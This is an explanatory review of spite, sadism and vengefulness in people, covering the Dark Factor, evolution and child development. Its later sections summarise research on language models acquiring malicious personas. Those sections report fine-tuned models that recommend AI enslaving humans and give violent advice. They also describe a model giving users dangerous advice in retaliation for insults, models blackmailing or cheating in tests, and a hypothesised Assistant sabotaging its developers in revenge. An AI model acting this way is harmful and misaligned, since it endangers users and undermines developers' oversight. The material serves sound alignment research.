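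They reply that D hardly depends on which statements one uses. They removed near-duplicate statements and reworded many others so that agreement was the benign answer to half of the statements, compared with 10 of 93 in the 2018 research. In *On the (number of) aversive traits*, Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023) estimated D from 16 traits, including spitefulness, sadism and vengefulness, and again from 63,002 smaller combinations of them. Of the combinations with six or more traits, 99% produced estimates that correlated above 0.93 with the 16-trait estimate. The correlation was 0.85 for both the dark triad and the dark tetrad, lower than for most combinations of their size.

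This addresses the worry about particular statements better than the worry about overlapping concepts. If every questionnaire in the pool includes some statements about callousness, every large sample of statements from the pool will include some too. The smaller versions of D also used some of the same answers as the full version, so some of their agreement with it was guaranteed.

Another objection is that D is a new name for traits psychologists had already described. Honesty-humility is one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality, and people low on it are greedy, deceitful and pretentious. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* mentions researchers who think low honesty-humility, or low agreeableness in the older five-factor model, explains the common core better than D.

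Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility*, found that D and low honesty-humility share about 66% of their variation. But D better predicted dark traits four years later, and it was more closely tied to distrust and lack of empathy, while low honesty-humility was more closely tied to pretentiousness. They add that foot length and body weight are different things even though they correlate at about 0.8. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because we measure length and weight in different ways, whereas we measure both D and honesty-humility by asking people similar questions. Spite is still a good test of whether the two traits differ, because a greedy person shouldn't want to pay money to see a disliked classmate fail an exam, and D is meant to cover that wish.

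Horsten's doctoral thesis (2023) includes a paper arguing that D also differs from agreeableness. But the HEXACO model makes it hard to treat the dark traits as one. It places vengefulness and bad temper under low agreeableness, and greed and deceit under low honesty-humility, and the two dimensions are supposed to be independent. D correlates with both, so we can't tell from a D score alone whether someone is a calm swindler or an honest person who holds grudges.

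A general factor leaves out differences between the traits. According to *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on personality and crime, each of the dark triad traits predicts different kinds of antisocial behaviour. Researchers also disagree on how many traits to count. Dulović, Smyth and Waldeck tested a dark tetrad questionnaire in 11 countries and found that a version with five traits fitted better than the original four.

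Moshagen and colleagues respond that, once they take D into account, the specific traits rarely improve predictions of behaviour. That may be true of cheating on a coin toss, which a callous, greedy or spiteful person might be equally ready to do. It is less likely to be true of the experiments that separate these motives. D alone gives no reason to expect one person to punish a cheat in secret and another to enjoy making a noise only if it gives someone a migraine. Sadism may also be somewhat distinct from the other traits, since groups of four traits that included it matched the full D slightly less well than most groups did.

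### Would the traits come together in AI?

The hopeful argument about AI is that dark traits go together in people, for reasons nobody fully understands, so they might also go together in AI systems. Evidence of one trait would then be a warning of the others, and training that made a system less callous or manipulative would probably also make it less spiteful.

One reply is that the dark traits may not be tied together in an AI system, because it may lack the causes that link them in people. The same genes could affect both empathy and self-control, and a harsh childhood could leave someone both distrustful and cruel. ScienceAlert describes a 2025 paper which found that D was higher in countries and US states with worse social conditions. This doesn't prove that the conditions produce D, and even if they do, an AI system has not lived through them.

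A language model might pick up the pattern without the causes, however. If cruel people in its training text are usually also deceitful and vengeful, a model that has learned to predict cruel characters may also learn to predict the other two traits in them. Clustering in language models is therefore plausible, but it would reflect how people write about the traits, which may differ from how the traits occur in people. Fiction has many avengers who are otherwise honourable, so a model might learn to keep vengefulness separate from the other dark traits.

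The human data also concern differences between people, which don't show what happens when one individual changes. People who exercise a lot tend to have a slower resting pulse, but anyone's pulse speeds up during exercise. Similarly, spiteful people may be more sadistic on average even if making one person less spiteful wouldn't change their sadism. Training a model changes one individual, so the human data don't show whether training it to be less spiteful would also make it less sadistic.

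Even if a model had something like D, training it against spite would reduce the other traits only if the training lowered D. For example, a developer might penalise a model for paying to destroy another player's money, and the model might learn only that it shouldn't do this in games.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train a model against spite that leaves the model itself worse off, using no examples of the other traits, and then test it for revenge that can't deter anyone, for harm that depends on the victim's pain being real, and for manipulation. A second copy, given the same amount of unrelated training, would show whether further training alone explained any improvement. A third, trained to be cautious in general, would show whether the first had only become less likely to do anything drastic. The researchers would then repeat the experiment starting from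 each of the other traits.

If training against any one trait reduced all of them, and did so in several different models, developers could reasonably treat the traits as a group. If training against callousness reduced manipulation but not revenge, the causes would look more like the three overlapping characteristics in the table, and developers would have to deal with vengefulness separately. Some fine-tuning experiments on dark traits try to show that training a model to be cruel also makes it deceitful. That would not be enough to justify treating the traits as a group, because training a model to have one dark trait might bring out several others even if training against any single trait doesn't remove them all.

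## How these dispositions evolved and how they develop in children

If the dark traits occur together in people because of shared causes, those causes probably lie in our evolutionary history, genes or upbringing. Vengefulness is fairly easy to explain by evolution, because a reputation for revenge deters attackers. Spite is harder to explain, because natural selection should work against animals that have fewer offspring just so that another animal also has fewer.

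### When natural selection favours spite

In 1970 the biologist William Hamilton worked out how spite could evolve anyway. His answer depends on relatedness, *r*, which measures how genetically similar two animals are compared with the average for their population. It is positive for close relatives and negative for animals that are less alike than average. Suppose an animal gives up *c* surviving offspring to deprive another of *h*. Natural selection favours this if

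−*r* × *h* > *c*

which requires *r* to be negative. A gene for harming others can then spread because the victims are unlikely to carry it, and their losses leave more room for animals that do. The condition has the same form as the one in the simple model of spite, with *r* in place of the weight *a*.

In a small population, relatedness (*r*) is negative even between ordinary animals. An animal's relatedness to itself is 1, and its average relatedness to the whole population, itself included, is 0 by definition. In a population of *N*, its relatedness to the others must therefore average −1/(*N* − 1). If *N* is 11, that is −0.1, and natural selection favours giving up 1 offspring to deprive another animal of 20, because 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than 1. If *N* is 101, *r* is only −0.01, and 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, so selection doesn't favour the same act.

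Group size matters to the evolution of spite because reproductive success is relative. When the next generation has a fixed number of places, any place a rival's offspring lose goes to another animal's offspring. In a group of 11, the offspring of the animal that harmed the rival get a good share of those places, but in a group of 101 they get very few.

But Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) pointed out in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that an animal that gains in this way isn't being spiteful. In the example with 11 animals, the two involved lose 21 places in total. If all 11 share those places equally, the harmful animal gets back 21/11, or about 1.9, in return for the 1 it gave up. Patel and colleagues call this selfish. Earlier models made it look spiteful because they counted what the animal gave up but not what it got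 back.

By their analysis, true spite can evolve only if animals aim the harm at those less closely related to them. They calculate relatedness as

*r* = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) / (1 − *Q*₂)

where *Q*₁ is the probability that the harmful animal shares a gene with its victim, and *Q*₂ is the same probability for the animals that benefit from the victim's loss. If *Q*₁ is 0.25 and *Q*₂ is 0.5, *r* is −0.5, and the harm only has to be more than twice the cost. An animal that attacks at random has the same *Q* for both groups, so *r* is zero and spite can't evolve.

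Few animals meet this condition. In some parasitic wasps, a single egg divides into many identical larvae inside a caterpillar, and some of them become soldiers that kill less closely related larvae. The soldiers are sterile, so only their relatives can benefit from the killing. Male fig wasps fight fiercely over females, especially when there are few males in the fig. Biologists have suggested that this is spite too, but Patel and colleagues think it is selfish unless the males spare their kin.

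Their distinction depends on how a behaviour affects the number of offspring, not on its motive. An animal that attacked all its rivals because it wanted them to do badly would have a spiteful preference in the wide sense, even if the attacks left it with more offspring. Such a preference could therefore evolve wherever reproduction depends on relative success, and Macé and colleagues worry that scoring AI systems against one another could favour it for the same reason.

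But Hamilton's small-group effect is probably too weak to explain much human spite. In a group of 11, it corresponds to a weight of only −0.1 on another member's success. The −0.22 that Levine assigned to the middle type of player would require a group of five or six, and the spiteful type's −0.9 would require a group of about two. The comparison is rough, since Levine's weights are for money and Hamilton's are for offspring, but our ancestors usually had more than one or two competitors.

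### Chimpanzees and monkeys

Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested whether one of our closest living relatives has these dispositions in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007). A captive chimpanzee could collapse a table, depriving another chimpanzee of the food on it. When the other had stolen the food by sliding the table out of reach, the victim collapsed it half the time, according to Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed*. Jensen described the robbed chimpanzees as "exploding black balls of rage". But chimpanzees did not collapse the table merely because another was eating food they couldn't reach.

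The experiment shows that chimpanzees retaliate, but not why. A chimpanzee that spoils a thief's meal may want the thief to lose out, or may have learned that thieves come back less often when stealing gets them nothing. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need something like the hidden punishments that Crockett and colleagues used with people.

*The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* also found no sign of spite. Chimpanzees could perform an easy action that gave another chimpanzee access to food in some tests and blocked its access in others. They were equally likely to do it in both cases, and they soon lost interest if they got nothing themselves.

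Chimpanzees are less indifferent towards someone who has wronged them. The Max Planck Society's *Vengeance is sweet* describes an experiment in which one zookeeper regularly fed the chimpanzees and another took their food away. When a third person pretended to beat the zookeepers with a stick, many chimpanzees made an effort to watch the one who had taken their food being hit.

*Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes an experiment in which capuchin monkeys, unlike chimpanzees, were as likely to remove a partner's food when the partner simply had more as when it had stolen the food. This looks like spite, though envy would also explain it. The result makes it harder to explain how spite evolved, because capuchins are much more distantly related to us than chimpanzees are. Spite may have evolved more than once, chimpanzees may have lost it, or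 the two experiments may not be comparable.

### Children who would rather have nothing

Young children often refuse a share smaller than another child's, even if that leaves them with nothing. McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken (2014), in *Children reject inequity out of spite*, asked whether children do this to deprive the other child or because they are frustrated. According to the Yale Daily News, they compared two situations. In one, the child could accept one Skittle while a partner got four, or refuse so that neither got any. In the other, the partner already had four Skittles, and the child could accept or refuse only their own.

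Children aged 4 to 9 refused more often when refusing deprived the partner, but adults did not. In the simple model, a child who refuses when it deprives the partner has an *a* below −0.25. No value of *a* can explain a refusal that doesn't deprive the partner, just as in the impunity game.

McAuliffe and colleagues call the motive spite, but envy would produce the same result, since the partner was always ahead. The experiment rules out revenge as the usual explanation, because the partner hadn't chosen the unequal shares. That may be why the adults behaved differently here than in the ultimatum game, where the proposer has done something to annoy them.

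Frustration still accounts for some refusals. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* found that children turned down some small shares even without a partner, though they did so more often with one. Some of the 8- and 9-year-olds also refused to have more than their partner, which neither spite nor envy would explain.

Other children seem to want to be ahead. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* found that adults disliked having more than others, but children sought it. It suggests that children might even give something up to stay ahead. A child like this resembles the competitive player in the simple model.

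Children also begin paying to see wrongdoers suffer around the time they start school. In another part of the research the Max Planck Society describes, children could spend coins, and go without stickers, to watch someone punish a puppet. Six-year-olds paid to watch if the puppet had behaved badly, and their faces showed pleasure. Four- and five-year-olds did not. The six-year-olds' enjoyment resembles sadism, but it depended on the puppet having done wrong, whereas a purely sadistic child would also have paid to watch the well-behaved puppet suffer.

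### From eight to seventeen

The most detailed evidence on older children comes from Fehr, Glätzle-Rützler and Sutter (2013), in *The development of egalitarianism, altruism, spite and parochialism in childhood and adolescence*. They had 717 Austrian pupils make three choices between ways of dividing points, which were worth money, with an anonymous pupil of the same age. The pupil choosing could take:

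- 1 point each, or 1 for themselves and 0 for the other
- 1 point each, or 1 for themselves and 2 for the other
- 1 point each, or 2 for themselves and 0 for the other

The researchers classified pupils as spiteful if they left the other child with as little as possible in every decision. Pupils counted as egalitarian if they chose equal shares in the first two decisions, and as altruistic if they gave the other child as much as possible in both.

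| Age | Egalitarian | Altruistic | Spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 37% | 17% | 42% |
| 10–11 | 45% | 24% | 26% |
| 12–13 | 30% | 44% | 23% |
| 14–15 | 32% | 48% | 17% |
| 16–17 | 26% | 60% | 14% |

These pupils gave up nothing by making the spiteful choices, so the choices are spiteful only in the wide sense. Fehr and colleagues also note that a competitive pupil would have made the same choices.

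Selfish pupils might have picked at random in the first two decisions, since their own payoff was the same either way. A quarter of those who did would look spiteful by chance. Another quarter would give the other pupil less in the first decision and more in the second, which fits none of the three types. Only about 4% of the youngest pupils fell outside the three types, so random choices probably explain no more than about 4 of the 42 percentage points.

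Older pupils showed less malice when kindness required no sacrifice, but they were no more willing to make sacrifices for others. In the third decision, where an equal split meant giving up a point, only about one in ten pupils chose it, with no steady change by age.

The figure for the youngest group is the least certain. It comes from 71 children, after the researchers excluded 17 who misunderstood the task. It may also depend on the reward. In unpublished research that Fehr and colleagues cite, 79% of 8- and 9-year-olds chose one each over one for themselves and none for the other child when the rewards were sweets, compared with 54% when they were money. If that difference is real, many children who seem spiteful when the reward is money would not seem so when it is sweets.

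We also can't tell what caused the decline with age, because the study compared pupils of different ages rather than following the same pupils as they grew older. Older pupils may have had more practice at getting along with others, or may have been better at working out what would look good to the researchers.

The evidence on groups is stronger because the researchers decided whether the other pupil was a classmate or someone from another school. Among 8- and 9-year-olds, 44% were spiteful to a pupil from another school and 41% to a classmate. The difference became statistically significant at ages 12 to 13, and among 14- and 15-year-olds the figures were 30% and 7%.

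Fehr and colleagues relate this to a theory that altruism within groups and hostility between them evolved together, though they don't claim to have tested it. Their figures suggest that spite towards classmates was much rarer among the teenagers than among the younger children, while spite towards outsiders was only somewhat rarer, so the teenagers do not seem to have been more hostile to outsiders.

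### Children with little guilt or concern

Some children feel unusually little guilt or concern for other people's feelings. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits and study them partly because they resemble adult psychopathy. A child with these traits isn't necessarily spiteful or sadistic, but has less to hold them back if they have a reason to hurt someone.

Much of the evidence on genes comes from comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike, genes are probably the reason. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues analysed teachers' ratings of several thousand pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales. They estimated that genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between children with very high scores for callous-unemotional traits and other children. For antisocial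 behaviour, the estimate was about 80% among children who also had these traits but only about 30% among those who didn't.

These estimates apply to the range of homes the twins grew up in. They don't show that parents have no influence or that treatment can't work.

Callous-unemotional children tend to have harsher and less affectionate parents. Harshness might make children callous, callous children might exhaust their parents' patience, or parents and children might share genes that make them both less warm. In 2018 Rebecca Waller and colleagues ruled out genetic differences by studying identical twins whose parents treated them differently. The twin who received less warmth tended to have more callous-unemotional traits. Genes can't explain that difference, but the more callous twin might still have provoked the colder treatment.

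Adoption studies also separate genes from upbringing. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 adoptive families. Toddlers were more callous if their biological mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour. They were less callous if their adoptive mothers often praised and encouraged them, and this encouragement also weakened the link with the biological mother's history. That fits the idea that warm parenting can offset an inherited risk. But the researchers didn't assign parents to be warm, so easier children may have attracted more praise.

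Treatment trials can provide better causal evidence if researchers decide at random which families get help. In 2023 Samantha Perlstein and colleagues combined 60 studies of treatments for children with disruptive behaviour, not all of them randomised. Children with many callous-unemotional traits improved their behaviour about as much as the others, but had more serious problems both before and after treatment. On average the treatments had little effect on the traits themselves, though programmes that worked on parenting produced a small improvement. Some of that improvement may be due to parents expecting a change because they had taken part. Parenting therefore probably has some effect on callousness, but so far treatments have changed these children's behaviour more than their callousness.

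### Learning spite from other people

People might also pick up spite from those around them. *Investigating the effects of social information* tested this in its online game. Participants could spend up to 10 points to raise or lower their partner's score. Before they decided, the experimenters told most of them what earlier players had supposedly done. Some read that most players had lowered their partner's score, and others that most had raised it or left it alone. Some read the same kinds of information about the highest earner instead, and a control group read nothing about earlier players.

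On average, people who read about kindness spent about 1.25 points more on helping than those who read about spite, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.35. Most people were still kind after reading about spite. Whether the example came from the majority or the highest earner made no clear difference.

Neither kind of news had a clear effect compared with no news. The best estimates were 0.89 points more help after reading about kindness and 0.36 less after reading about spite. Reading that others had done nothing reduced help by almost the same amount, 0.35 points. This suggests that people who read about spite may have felt less obliged to be generous but no keener to do harm.

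It was a weak test of social learning, since participants read one sentence about strangers and made one decision, whereas people spend years among their friends and teammates. Footballers foul more often if their peers or coaches approve, but this is only a correlation, and aggressive players may choose aggressive teams.

A mathematical model suggests that contact over time could matter more. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) let simulated individuals change both how they behaved and whom they dealt with. When both changed together, individuals could come to harm others even though it also hurt themselves. Spite could therefore spread this way, but the model doesn't show that it does among people.

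### From childhood to adulthood

Much less is known about how sadism develops. Cruelty to people or animals is a symptom of conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently break rules and violate others' rights. But a child may hurt an animal out of curiosity, anger or carelessness, and the diagnosis doesn't require enjoyment. The puppet experiment measured enjoyment, but only of punishment. Researchers would need to test whether some children enjoy seeing an innocent person suffer, then retest the same children as adults.

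Childhood spite is also hard to connect with adult spite because researchers measure them differently. Children usually divide sweets or small sums of money, while adults often fill in questionnaires about neighbours and colleagues. Marcus and colleagues point out that American psychiatrists have an official criterion for spite in oppositional defiant disorder, which is mainly a childhood diagnosis. A child meets it by being "spiteful or vindictive at least twice within the past 6 months". The criterion combines spite with vengefulness, so a child who only retaliates can also meet it.

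Fehr and colleagues observe that their oldest pupils were about as spiteful as adults in other experiments. But those adults had to pay to reduce another player's earnings, while the pupils' spiteful choices were free. Some of the pupils might have chosen differently if they had to lose a point to be spiteful, so the similar rates are weak evidence that spitefulness stops changing at the end of adolescence.

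## What language models take over from human text

A language model has no genes or parents that could make it callous. If it takes over spite, sadism or vengefulness from people, it probably gets them from what people have written. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. Human text is full of spite, cruelty and revenge.
2. To predict that text, a model has to represent these as traits of characters, and learn which traits go together.
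3. Later training selects one persona from the characters the model can already represent.
4. A small amount of further training can shift that persona towards a malicious one.
5. The shifted persona acts maliciously as well as talking that way.

Someone could accept the first three and still expect a well-trained assistant to be harmless, so a lot depends on the last two.

### What the text contains

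People write a great deal about cruelty and revenge, but it is not obvious which of this writing affects a model. One way to find out is to look at the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes with every word. Researchers can train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split this activity into "features", each of which tends to be active on one kind of content, such as mockery or safety warnings.

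In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) took 23 features that could make a model give malicious answers and searched a million web documents for those that activated each feature most strongly. They found fan pages about villains, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports about vigilantes that presented harm as self-defence. Some features responded to a style more than a subject, such as sarcastic criticism of almost anything.

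The companies that made these models haven't published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues used an open collection of web pages that is probably similar. The researchers don't know whether the models learned the features from documents like these. Another problem is that people who write about cruelty often condemn it. A model that learns from a crime report how the attacker behaved also learns how the victim and the judge reacted.

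### From text to characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why a model that only predicts text would learn about character. Their example is a short story, partly written by a model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each character knows and wants.

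Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity. Each emotion had its own pattern, which also appeared when other text implied the emotion without naming it. Other researchers have found similar patterns for character traits. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and others that broke down a pattern for "evil" into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), such patterns form early in pretraining.

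Models seem to represent malicious traits and to group some of them together. But "evil" is a broad category, and these findings don't show whether a model represents spite, sadism and vengefulness separately or as a single thing. A model can also represent a trait without having it, just as a novelist can understand a sadistic character well enough to write one convincingly without being a sadist.

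### Selecting the assistant

Marks and colleagues think that a language model can play many characters, and that the later stages of training teach it to play a particular one, which they call the Assistant. Each reply in the training examples is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If the replies are helpful and polite, the model plays a helpful and polite character, and bases that character's other traits on similar characters in its training text.

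This would explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. No developer would have trained it to claim that, but it is the kind of thing a human shopkeeper might say. Evidence from inside the models also supports this explanation. *Tracing Persona Vectors* found that patterns taken from early in pretraining still change the finished model's behaviour, and it concludes that later training strengthens or weakens existing traits rather than building new ones.

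In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text affects how a model behaves. They trained four fairly small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

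The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios but not others.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
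| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The benefit also lasted through later training. When the finished models were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

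The added documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, and only in the situations they covered. After later training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, although Tice and colleagues report that adding such documents in other ways did have a lasting bad effect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do permanent damage.

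It also provides little evidence about malice. The documents were about AI systems, not cruel or vengeful people. The researchers wrote the questions so that the misaligned action would be useful for many different goals, for example by helping the AI avoid being shut down, and a model could have chosen it for purely strategic reasons.

If later training selects a persona, that is mostly reassuring, because developers select a helpful one. Marks and colleagues suggest another way malice could enter. A model that represents the Assistant as a humanlike character mistreated by its developers might also represent it as resentful, and the Assistant might then sabotage the developers in revenge. They present this as a possibility, not an observed result.

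### When a small change spreads

The best-known evidence that a small change can make a persona malicious is emergent misalignment. In experiments published in *Nature* and summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. As expected, the new version wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave no misaligned answers to them. Some of the misaligned answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

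Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of person would slip security flaws into someone's code without telling them. A malicious person might, so the training examples are evidence that the Assistant is malicious, and the model portrays it as malicious in other conversations too. This account also explains why the effect disappears if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, since someone who writes it on request is only following instructions.

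Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this change inside GPT-4o by comparing the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that corresponded to misaligned personas. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, could be used to predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues add that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on only a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's good behaviour.

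Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four other models. When they increased the activity of a single feature in Google's Gemma 3, 62% of its answers became misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The strongest feature made the model present itself as a harmful assistant with cruel plans, but most of the features shared a theme of wanting power and control and seeing ethics as an obstacle. That is closer to megalomania than to spite or sadism, since someone who wants power may not care whether other people suffer.

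The same research gives a reason to doubt that human text alone can make an assistant malicious. Vetter and colleagues took the documents that had most strongly activated three of the features, turned them into answers to users' questions, and fine-tuned models on them. At most 4.6% of the fine-tuned models' answers were misaligned, and in that case about a third were incoherent. They then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these produced up to 10.8% misaligned answers, with much less incoherence. For Gemma 3, the rate reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents.

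Both the subject of the documents and their form or phrasing mattered. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that questions and answers written by a model do this more efficiently. On this view, training on text about villains gives a model the ability to play one, but something else has to make it do so when a user asks for help.

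In emergent misalignment, narrow training may do more than change a model's character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, some of the malicious answers might come from a model that can no longer play its usual character reliably, rather than from one that is consistently playing a villain.

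### Stories about people who take revenge

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to transferring vengefulness from human characters to a model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most of the stories, both stay polite and the advice is good. In 100 stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and the stories say nothing about how an AI should behave.

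After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In one example, it gave a user sensible safety advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user sent a rude message. A version trained only on the polite stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users.

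Although this looks like revenge, the model may have learned to follow an insult with bad advice without anything like a wish to get even. The same method can give a model habits that have no motive. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever somebody told them not to do something, and the model learned to do that too. The insult experiment therefore shows that a disposition to retaliate can pass from human characters to an AI assistant, but it doesn't show that a preference for harming the offender can.

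The researchers also tested which characters influence the model most. When helpful and dismissive characters had different habits, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. If this holds more generally, a kind and competent character who takes revenge when provoked may be a more dangerous influence than an obvious villain, because the kind character has more in common with the assistant.

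The result also complicates Marks and colleagues' account, because a story about two people changed how the Assistant behaved even though it is not direct evidence about the Assistant's character. Whether the characters were human did not seem to matter much, since stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect in preliminary experiments.

But these stories were far more concentrated than anything in ordinary training. When the researchers mixed some of the stories into text resembling normal pretraining data, the habits transferred much less. Also, a model wrote the stories, so the experiment doesn't show that human fiction would have the same effect.

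### Talking and acting

Much of the evidence for emergent misalignment consists of models' answers to questions, such as the statement that AI should enslave humans. These answers could show that a model will talk like a villain without showing that it would act like one.

Some of the evidence concerns more than a model's words. Bad advice about a circuit breaker could hurt a user who followed it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect how often it resorts to blackmail in tests and how often it cheats to get a better score. These patterns come from human text and influence the model's actions, but blackmail and cheating are usually means to something else.

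If a model had a consistent malicious persona, its description of itself should also match its behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and that their ratings correlated strongly with how harmful their answers were. But in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a model on six kinds of bad example and found that some versions that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems. A single malicious persona doesn't easily explain the versions that identified as aligned. Because such versions exist, asking a model about its character can miss a problem.

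### Fine-tuning on personality questionnaires

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested the transfer of dark traits more directly by comparing people with models fine-tuned on psychologists' questionnaires. They first gave 318 people a dark triad test and an empathy test. Most participants also judged moral dilemmas and played games about risk and lying.

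The researchers then took seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and fine-tuned eight versions of each. They trained the Machiavellian version on the 36 statements from two Machiavellianism questionnaires, pairing each statement with the most Machiavellian answer, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They made narcissistic and psychopathic versions in the same way, and a fourth version that combined all three traits. They trained the other four versions on the opposite answers. They then gave the models some of the tests the people had taken, including a dark triad questionnaire that shared no statements with the training examples.

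One part of the empathy test measures "affective dissonance", which means reacting to others' feelings in the wrong way, such as with joy at their pain. It is scored in reverse, so a lower score means less empathy and more pleasure at others' pain. The original models averaged 4.64 out of 5, and the Machiavellian versions averaged 2.39.

In half of the moral dilemmas, harming someone would serve a greater good, so a utilitarian would approve but someone with a strict rule against harm would not. In the other half, both would reject the harm. The lying task had three situations in which a lie would benefit the model at another player's expense.

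| Trained on | Affective dissonance score | Approved harm for a greater good | Approved harm that both views reject | Selfish lies, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 4.64 | 50% | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.39 | 71% | 54% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 3.17 | 68% | 40% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 2.89 | 71% | 50% | 1.53 |

The training examples contained no instructions to lie or approve of harm, but training on a few dozen questionnaire answers made the models more likely to do both. The versions trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the original models on the dark triad test, so the changes weren't just damage from fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a small amount of training data can bring out a wider set of dark traits. Psychologists wrote the questionnaire statements, which also suggests that the training examples don't all have to come from a model, though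 Lulla and colleagues tested for different things than Vetter and colleagues did.

The affective dissonance result is the closest thing here to sadism, but it comes from a questionnaire. The models answered as someone who enjoys others' pain would, which doesn't establish that they enjoyed anything or would do harm to cause such pain. Lulla and colleagues didn't train any model on sadism or spite, and none of their tests let a model give something up just to make another player worse off. Callousness could also explain why the models approved of harm that both moral views reject, because the harm in such a dilemma still serves some purpose, though not one good enough to justify it.

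The training didn't separate the three traits well either. The table gives the average scores on the dark triad test, from 1 to 5.

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

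Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on, partly because the original models already did. But psychopathy rose the most in every version. The Machiavellian versions ended up with higher psychopathy scores than the psychopathic ones, perhaps because OpenAI's rules forced the researchers to leave 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements out of the training for its models. The fine-tuning seems to have produced a generally nasty character more than three distinct ones, which fits the idea that models learn dark traits together.

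The statistics make the results look more certain than they are. Each model took the tests five times, and the analysis counted every run as a separate observation, which is like counting one person who answers a questionnaire five times as five people. There were only seven starting models, four of them closely related OpenAI models. The psychopathic versions' affective dissonance scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.68. That is close to the maximum possible on a five-point scale, so some runs must have scored very low and others very high.

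Lulla and colleagues say that the models reproduce the human pattern, but the evidence for parts of that pattern is weak. They call affective dissonance the central link between the dark traits in people, but in their own analysis of the two questionnaires, affective resonance (sharing others' feelings), another part of the empathy test, was more central. They also point out that the narcissistic models, like narcissistic people, were better at understanding what others feel. But their statistical model of narcissism in people predicted new cases slightly worse than guessing the average.

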